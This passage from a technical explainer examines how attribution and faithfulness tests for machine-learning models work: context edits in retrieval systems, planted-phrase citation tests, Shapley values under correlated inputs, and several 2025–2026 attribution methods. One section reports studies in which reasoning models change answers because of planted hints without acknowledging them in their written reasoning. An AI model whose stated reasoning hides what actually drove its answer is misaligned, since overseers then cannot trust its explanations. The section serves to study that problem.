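Replacing the crucial information gives a clearer result than removing it. If the puzzle had 720 pieces instead of 360, a model that uses the number should answer 2. An analyst can also change "The capital of Germany is Berlin" to "The capital of Germany is Hamburg" and leave the rest of the passage unchanged. If the model then answers Hamburg, it uses the passage. If it still answers Berlin, it may have ignored the passage, or it may have noticed the conflict and preferred its memory. That answer therefore doesn't prove that the original one came from memory.

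An answer such as Paris would suggest that the edit had disrupted the model. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) uses a similar control in experiments that disable internal parts of a model, counting the answers that match neither the model's memory nor the context. These answers remained fairly rare, and excluding them did not change the trend in the results.

### Citations that follow the wording

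Some systems attach a citation to each sentence of an answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a correct citation, whose source supports the sentence, from a faithful one, whose source also influenced the sentence. A model that answers from memory and then looks for a matching passage can produce a correct but unfaithful citation.

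To test for this, they took short phrases from answers by Command R+, a model designed for such systems, and appended them to other documents. The model then cited the altered document 12% of the time when it was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

These rates don't show how often the model would have cited the same documents without the phrase. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) added that control in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model, and planted four words from the model's own sentence. These are their results on the Natural Questions dataset.

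| Passage that received the words | Cited with the words | Cited without them |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved, but not cited for this sentence | 14.0% | 0% |
| From an unrelated question | 10.8% | 0% |
| Already cited for another sentence | 84.1% | 100% |

The third row counts a citation anywhere in the answer. Its raw rate is very misleading because the experimenters chose passages that the model already cited, and the model cited all of them again without the planted words. The control in the first row is necessarily zero, because removing the four words restores the original prompt. On three other datasets, the rates for this kind of passage were 9.1%, 14.8% and 2.9%. Three models that developers had trained further from the same base, with rewards for correct answers, did no better overall. Khan and Bhuyan could reliably have detected a difference of about seven percentage points.

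In one case, the model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker and cited an article about him. After "Heath Ledger plays the" was added to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead. This proves that the citation depends on matching words, but not that the answer came from memory, since the model may have taken it from the Ledger article and then attached the wrong citation number. Testing that would require changing the article. The 14% rate measures how often deliberately planted words change the citation, not how often ordinary citations are unfaithful. A further control could append four words from an unrelated sentence to check that the citation changed because the words matched, and not because text was added.

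### Hints that change the answer

A hint in the prompt works like a planted feature. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, such as a Stanford professor's opinion or a supposed answer key. Each hint pointed to a wrong option chosen at random. Young counted a hint as influential if the model changed its answer to that option, which happened in 20.2% to 44.6% of cases, depending on the model.

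These models write out their reasoning before they answer, and many people read it as an explanation of the answer. Young therefore checked whether the reasoning acknowledged each influential hint. The share of hints acknowledged ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% between models. These figures depend partly on how acknowledgement is judged. For the same 10,276 responses, one language model classified 69.7% as acknowledging the hint, while a keyword search backed by three other models classified 82.6% that way.

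Some answers may also have changed by chance, because each model answered each question only once without a hint. Suppose a model gives a different answer on 9% of repeated runs, spread evenly over the other three options. About 3% of its answers would then move to the hinted option by chance. This would matter little for hints that changed half of the answers, but hints about what the model had supposedly answered before succeeded in only 650 of 5,976 runs, or 11%, so more than a quarter of those successes could be chance. Reasoning that left out the hint in those cases would be accurate, and this kind of hint had the lowest acknowledgement rate, 35.5%. Repeating the questions without hints would show how often answers change by chance.

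Mentioning a hint isn't proof of influence either. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model may mention a hint only while checking an answer it has already reached. *Thought Branches* (2025) proposes restarting the model many times from different points in its reasoning and comparing the distributions of final answers. This can show where a hint takes effect even if the text never mentions it.

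### What each result licenses

The table ranks the experiments by how directly their results bear on whether a model uses an input. A positive result in the planted-feature test means that the attribution found the feature. In the human-agreement test, it means that the map matches people's judgments. In all the others, it means that the output, accuracy or citation changed.

| Experiment | A positive result shows | A negative result shows |
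|---|---|---|
| Editing one input, with the output otherwise repeatable | The model uses that input | No response to this edit in these cases |
| Planted feature with reassigned labels | The method can find this kind of feature in this kind of network | The method misses a feature that the network must use |
| Planted hint or phrase, with a control | The added text influences the answer or citation | This wording had no detectable effect |
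| Decorrelated test set | The model relies on the input or on something that changed with it | Any reliance has little effect on total accuracy |
| Deleting inputs | The model responds to the lost content or to the gap | The inputs are unused, or others stand in for them |
| Removing inputs and retraining | The removed inputs held information that the rest lack | The remaining data, or the gaps, suffice for a new model |
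| Agreement with human judgement | The map looks plausible | The map looks implausible |

The first two experiments complement each other, because planting tests the method while editing tests the network. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing the method before analysing a real network. The analyst trains another network that must use a feature similar to the suspected artifact, and checks whether the method highlights that feature. If it does, the analyst can use the method to decide where to look in the real network, then edit the highlighted region to confirm that the network responds.

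## Can credit go to one input when several carry the same information?

When two inputs are always equal, the functions x1, x2 and ½x1 + ½x2 give the same output on every real case, so they are observationally equivalent. An analyst can still tell them apart by editing a single input. The table shows what happens to each output when x1 changes from 1 to 0 and x2 stays at 1, along with the Shapley values that marginal fill-in gives at (1, 1).

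| Model | Output at (1, 1) | Output at (0, 1) | Score of X1 | Score of X2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| x2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| ½x1 + ½x2 | 1 | ½ | ¼ | ¼ |

Both inputs are weakly relevant whichever model we have, but for any one of these models, there is a definite answer to how credit divides between the inputs. It is harder to explain why training produced that model and whether it would do so again.

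### What decides which model training produces

All three models fit the training data equally well, but regularization, which adds a penalty on the weights to the training error, can determine which one training produces. Among models of the form w1·x1 + w2·x2 whose weights sum to 1, ridge regression produces the average, because it penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which is smallest when both are ½. The Lasso penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which is 1 for every split from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so the result depends on the program. A program that starts with both weights at zero and fits one at a time gives the first input all the weight it can, which leaves none for the second. An elastic net includes a squared penalty, which favours equal weights among these splits. This is why it helped Chen and colleagues recover more of the true genes.

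If the inputs are only near-copies, one usually predicts slightly better in a given sample, and the Lasso often gives it all the weight. In another sample, the other input may predict better and get the weight instead.

The inputs' units also affect how credit is divided. Suppose the second column records the same quantity in units half as large, so its numbers are twice as big. The Lasso then uses only the second column, because a weight of ½ there gives the same output as a weight of 1 on the first. Ridge regression gives the columns weights of 1/5 and 2/5, so the second supplies four fifths of the output. For this reason, analysts usually rescale their inputs before fitting.

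Without a penalty, the initial weights determine which solution gradient descent reaches. Each step changes a weight in proportion to its input, so the weights of two equal inputs change by the same amount and their difference stays constant. Starting from (0, 0), training ends at (½, ½). Starting from (0.3, −0.5), it ends at (0.9, 0.1). The same happens in the first layer of a neural network, where each hidden unit keeps the initial difference between its weights for the two copies unless a penalty shrinks it. How a network divides its reliance between copies therefore depends partly on its random starting weights.

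When two inputs are identical, a decision tree can split on either one and divide the cases the same way, so the program chooses between them by column order or at random. Random forests build their trees independently, so random tie-breaking divides the splits about evenly between the two inputs over many trees. In boosted trees, where each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, the input chosen first can get most of the credit for the information they share.

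### The range of reliance across good models

Inputs are rarely exact copies of each other, but near-copies also allow many models to be almost equally accurate. The Rashomon set contains all models of a given class whose error is within a chosen margin of the best model's. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

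In 2019 Fisher, Rudin and Dominici proposed reporting the smallest and largest reliance on an input across this set, a range they called model class reliance. They measure a single model's reliance as its error after shuffling the input divided by its ordinary error, so a value of 1 means that shuffling doesn't change the error.

For example, let X1 and X2 be standard normal with a correlation of 0.99, and let the target be their average plus noise with variance 1. The models are weighted averages of the two inputs. The best model weights them equally and has a mean squared error of 1, while f = x1 and f = x2 each have an error of 1.005. With a margin of 0.5%, the Rashomon set contains both of these models and every weighted average between them. Reliance on X1 ranges from 1, for f = x2, to 2.98, for f = x1. At a correlation of 0.5, the same margin allows only weights between 0.43 and 0.57,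 and the range narrows to 1.40–1.61.

If the lower end of the range is above 1, every good model in the class relies on the input, whereas if it is 1, at least one good model can do without it. The range also limits how much an unseen model can rely on the input, provided the model is one of the good models in the class. Here, at a correlation of 0.99, the limits are too wide to be useful, and an analyst who has the model can measure its reliance directly.

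### An impossibility result for rankings

Many people who use attributions look only at how the inputs rank. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), a preprint by independent researchers, states three requirements for a ranking.

- Faithful: if a model's attribution is larger for input j than for input k, the ranking puts j above k.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model.
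- Complete: for any two inputs, the ranking puts one above the other.

Suppose model f gives input j a larger score than input k, and model f′ gives k the larger score. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say j. If the ranking is stable, it also puts j first for f′. But a ranking faithful to f′ must put k first, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful to both models.

The argument uses collinearity, or strong correlation between inputs, only to explain why two such models exist. If j and k are interchangeable in the data, swapping their connections in any network that scores them unequally gives a network with the same expected error and the two scores swapped. If the training procedure also treats the two inputs alike, each order is equally likely, so any fixed ranking is wrong for half of the models on average. The result doesn't apply to ridge regression on two exact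 copies of an input, because it always produces the same model and gives the copies equal scores.

Caraker and colleagues call their proof deliberately simple, and the theorem is close to a restatement of its assumption. No single ranking can describe both f = x1 and f = x2. The conflict comes from the stability requirement, under which models that differ must share one ranking.

High correlation alone does not make two inputs switch order when ranked by contribution. In a breast cancer dataset, the inputs "worst perimeter" and "worst area" have a correlation of 0.98, and their order flipped at a rate of 48% across 50 boosted-tree models, close to the maximum of 50%. In loan data, age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but their order never changed because age contributed about three times as much.

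### How often rankings change

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets, using a different random seed for each model. They ranked each model's inputs by average absolute Shapley value and looked at every pair of inputs with a correlation above 0.5. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one such pair, more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about which input ranked higher. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 inputs and 93% for those with 20 or more.

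The preprint's introduction claims that the most important input changes in 68% of datasets, but the survey doesn't show this. It counts a dataset as unstable if even one pair of minor inputs trades places, and datasets with more inputs have more pairs that could do so. Caraker and colleagues consider 68% conservative because testing 20 models often misses a pair near the threshold. But pairs can also cross the threshold by chance. By their own calculation, a pair whose true rate of trading places is 5% crosses it 7.5% of the time, so 100 such pairs in a dataset would produce seven or eight false alarms on average.

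Some randomness in training is also necessary for the rankings to differ. With the random sampling of rows and columns turned off and the data fixed, all 50 models produced identical rankings.

When the researchers trained 20 small neural networks on the breast cancer data, 380 of the 435 pairs of inputs were unstable by the same 10% threshold. Because the scores were estimated from random samples, they also recalculated the scores 20 times for one fixed network. Only 47 pairs were then unstable, which is good evidence that most of the reversals came from differences between the networks. However, some of the 435 pairs are only weakly correlated, so correlation may not explain all the reversals.

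### What the machine-checked proofs cover

Caraker and colleagues verified 305 theorems and lemmas with Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Writing the argument for Lean exposed two contradictions in their first set of assumptions. Lean can confirm that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe real models.

The main theorem assumes only that two models with opposite scores exist. Many of the numerical results depend on axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. There are 16 axioms in total. One assumes that an input's attribution is proportional to how often the model uses it, which for trees means the number of splits. Even for boosted trees, the ratio of attribution to splits varied, with a standard deviation of 35% of its mean for trees with one split and 66% for trees of depth six. Other axioms give formulas for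 the number of splits. From these, Caraker and colleagues derive that the input chosen first gets 5.3 times the attribution of its partner at a correlation of 0.9. The split counts they measured differed by factors of only 1.3 at depth three and 1.9 at depth six.

These axioms are more doubtful for neural networks, which have no splits. The preprint suggests using the size of the gradient instead, but Shapley values need not be proportional to it, since an input that the network uses can have a gradient of zero. Training also adjusts all the weights together, so no input is chosen first. Caraker and colleagues accept part of this by limiting their result for neural networks to cases where training produces a dominant input in each correlated group. Random starting weights make the shares unequal, but they needn't make one input dominant. This objection doesn't affect the main theorem, which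 requires only that two scores differ.

### A changed ranking can be right both times

Retraining a model with a different random seed can change which inputs it relies on, so an audit's result can change and still be correct. If one seed produces f = x1 and another produces f = x2, an audit that reports x1 for the first model and x2 for the second is right both times. Caraker and colleagues give the example of an audit that checks whether a lending model relies on zip code as a proxy for race. After retraining, zip code may fall from third place to eighth, and they conclude that the audit's result depends on the seed and not on the model's actual reliance. But the retrained model may in fact rely less on zip code.

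A ranking can also change because the attribution method is noisy. To check for this, the analyst can recalculate the scores for the same model, as in the test with one fixed network, and edit the two inputs separately in each model. If the first model responds only to x1 and the second only to x2, the change in the ranking was correct.

The preprint's remedy is to train at least 25 models and average their absolute Shapley values. Inputs whose averages don't differ significantly count as tied, so the ranking is only partial. In simulations with correlations from 0.5 to 0.9, averaging over 25 models reduced the rate of reversals within correlated groups from 16–19% to 3–4%. It worked less well for worst perimeter and worst area, whose order still flipped 30% of the time with 25 models. The rate fell to zero with 50 models, but probably only because there were just 50 to choose from, so every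 average used the same ones. By the preprint's formula, reducing the rate for this pair to 5% would take about 120 models.

These averages describe the training procedure. Suppose the procedure produces f = x1 half the time and f = x2 the other half. The average scores at (1, 1) are then ¼ and ¼, which is wrong for both models. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is about the set of good models, not one model in use. For debugging, they recommend reporting the single model's scores with a warning.

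Caraker and colleagues are less careful about applicants who want to know why a bank refused them. In their simulation of 10,000 loan applications, 43% of the refused applicants got a different main reason depending on which of 25 models the bank used. The main reason switched most often between salary and bonus. They would give applicants reasons averaged across models. But if the bank's model uses salary and not bonus, an applicant who reapplies with a higher bonus will be refused again. The averaged reasons are better advice only if the bank is likely to retrain the model before the applicant reapplies.

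Applicants can reasonably complain that a random seed should not affect how a bank judges them. Averaging the explanations does not change the decisions, but the bank could average the outputs of the 25 models and base its decisions on the result. With marginal fill-in, the Shapley values of the averaged model are exactly the averages of the separate models' Shapley values, so the averaged values would describe the model in use. The preprint's method can still mislead because it averages absolute values. An input that raises the output in half of the models and lowers it equally in the other half gets a high score, although it has no effect in the averaged model.

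### Scoring correlated inputs as a group

The analyst can also give correlated inputs a single joint score. In the example of two equal inputs, the analyst keeps or replaces both together, drawing both replacement values from the same past case. At (1, 1), the pair then scores ½ for f = x1, for f = x2 and for their average. This score is correct for each model and doesn't change when retraining moves the weight from one copy to the other. Replacing the inputs together also avoids impossible inputs such as (1, 0).

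A group score shows whether the output depends on the information the group's inputs share, but it can miss how the model uses the individual inputs. For example, if x1 and x2 are always equal, the function f = x1 − x2 uses both, but the pair scores 0 because replacing one equal pair with another never changes the output.

The analyst also has to choose the groups. Caraker and colleagues suggest grouping inputs with correlations above 0.5, but two inputs that each correlate with a third may not correlate with each other. If A and B have a correlation of 0.6, and so do B and C, the correlation between A and C can be as low as −0.28. A rule that links all three could therefore group inputs that have little in common.

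Some group scores don't measure whether the model uses the group. *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (Sengupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scores an input by how consistently it moves in the same direction as the model's output, from 0 for always opposite to 1 for always together. Its BlockCIR method extends the score to groups without running the model on new inputs. For the two equal inputs X1 and X2, each input and the pair score 1, whichever copy the model uses. If X2 is instead the exact opposite of X1, their movements cancel and the pair scores ½, the same value the method assigns when there is no movement.

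### Sharing the credit: disentangled feature importance

Some analysts want every input that carries a signal to get credit, even if it duplicates another input. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026) propose a method for this in *Disentangled Feature Importance*. It transforms the inputs into independent components, measures each component's importance, and passes that importance back to the original inputs according to how strongly each one depends on the component.

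For normal inputs with correlation matrix Σ and a linear prediction with weights β, component j explains the variance

cj² = (the j-th entry of Σ^½β)²,

and input l receives

Σj (Σ^½)jl² · cj²,

where the first Σj is a sum over the components. Let the target be X1, and let X2 have a correlation of 0.99 with it. The two components then explain 57% and 43% of the variance. X1 receives 57% of the first and 43% of the second, which comes to 0.51 in total, and X2 receives the remaining 0.49. For two inputs and this target, the formula reduces to 1 − r²/2 and r²/2, exactly the shares that the Shapley value with conditional fill-in produced earlier.

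The scores describe how the inputs carry information about the target. Du and colleagues define them for the best possible prediction of the target's mean, and a trained model only helps to estimate that prediction. Two equally accurate networks that use different copies should therefore lead to the same scores. This suits a biologist who wants to find all the genes that reflect the same process. Du and colleagues also mention auditing black-box models as an application, but the 0.49 would mislead an auditor who needs to know which inputs a particular model uses.

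Du and colleagues make clear that the division of credit also depends on the transformation. There are infinitely many ways to turn two correlated normal inputs into independent components, because rotating one pair of independent components gives another. Different choices can divide the credit differently.

### Testing for redundancy: MinShap

In *MinShap*, Zheng and Raskutti (2026) look for inputs that an analyst can leave out. They score each input by the smallest of the contributions that the Shapley value averages. An input therefore gets a positive score only if it adds something to every set of other inputs.

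In one example, X1 influences X2, X2 influences X3, and X3 influences the target. X1 has variance 1, and X2, X3 and the target each equal the previous variable plus independent noise with variance 1. An input's contribution is the additional variance in the target that it explains when added to the inputs already included.

| Order | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1, X2, X3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X1, X3, X2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
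| X2, X1, X3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X2, X3, X1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X3, X1, X2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| X3, X2, X1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2/6 | 5/6 | 11/6 |
| Minimum (MinShap) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All three inputs have positive Shapley values, but X1 and X2 add nothing once X3 is known. MinShap correctly keeps only X3.

MinShap requires that an input which adds nothing to some set also adds nothing to any larger set. Correlated XOR violates this requirement. X1 adds nothing on its own, so MinShap gives it zero, even though no model can predict the target without it. Zheng and Raskutti rule out such cases by assuming that every independence in the data reflects the causal structure rather than an accidental cancellation. They also assume that the target doesn't influence any input. Diagnosing a disease from its symptoms violates this second assumption, because the disease causes the symptoms. MinShap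 can then give zero to a useful suppressor.

Their claim that these two assumptions guarantee the requirement for every larger set is too strong. Let A and B be independent inputs, let a third input be C = A + B, and let the target be B plus noise. A alone doesn't help predict the target, but it does help once we know C, because C − A equals B. But the method needs the requirement only for the set of all other inputs, and A adds nothing to that set because it contains B.

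Exact copies also violate the assumptions. If the target equals X1 and X2 is an exact copy of X1, each input is redundant given the other, so both score zero. An analyst who deleted every input with a zero score would lose all the information about the target, so it is safer to delete one input at a time and recalculate the scores after each deletion.

These methods differ most clearly when a network uses the less informative of two nearly identical inputs. Suppose the target is X1, the correlation is again 0.99, and training produces f = x2, which has a mean squared error of only 0.02.

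| Method | X1 | X2 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley values, mean square | 0 | 1 | Which inputs does this network use? |
| Average over retrained networks | Depends on training | Depends on training | How does this training procedure usually divide its reliance? |
| Group score, share of output variance | 1 for the pair | 1 for the pair | Does the output depend on what the pair measures? |
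| Disentangled feature importance | 0.51 | 0.49 | Which inputs carry information about the target? |
| MinShap | 0.02 | 0 | Which inputs add information to every set of others? |

Dropping X2 based on MinShap is sound when training a new network, but dropping it from the existing network would remove the only input that network uses.
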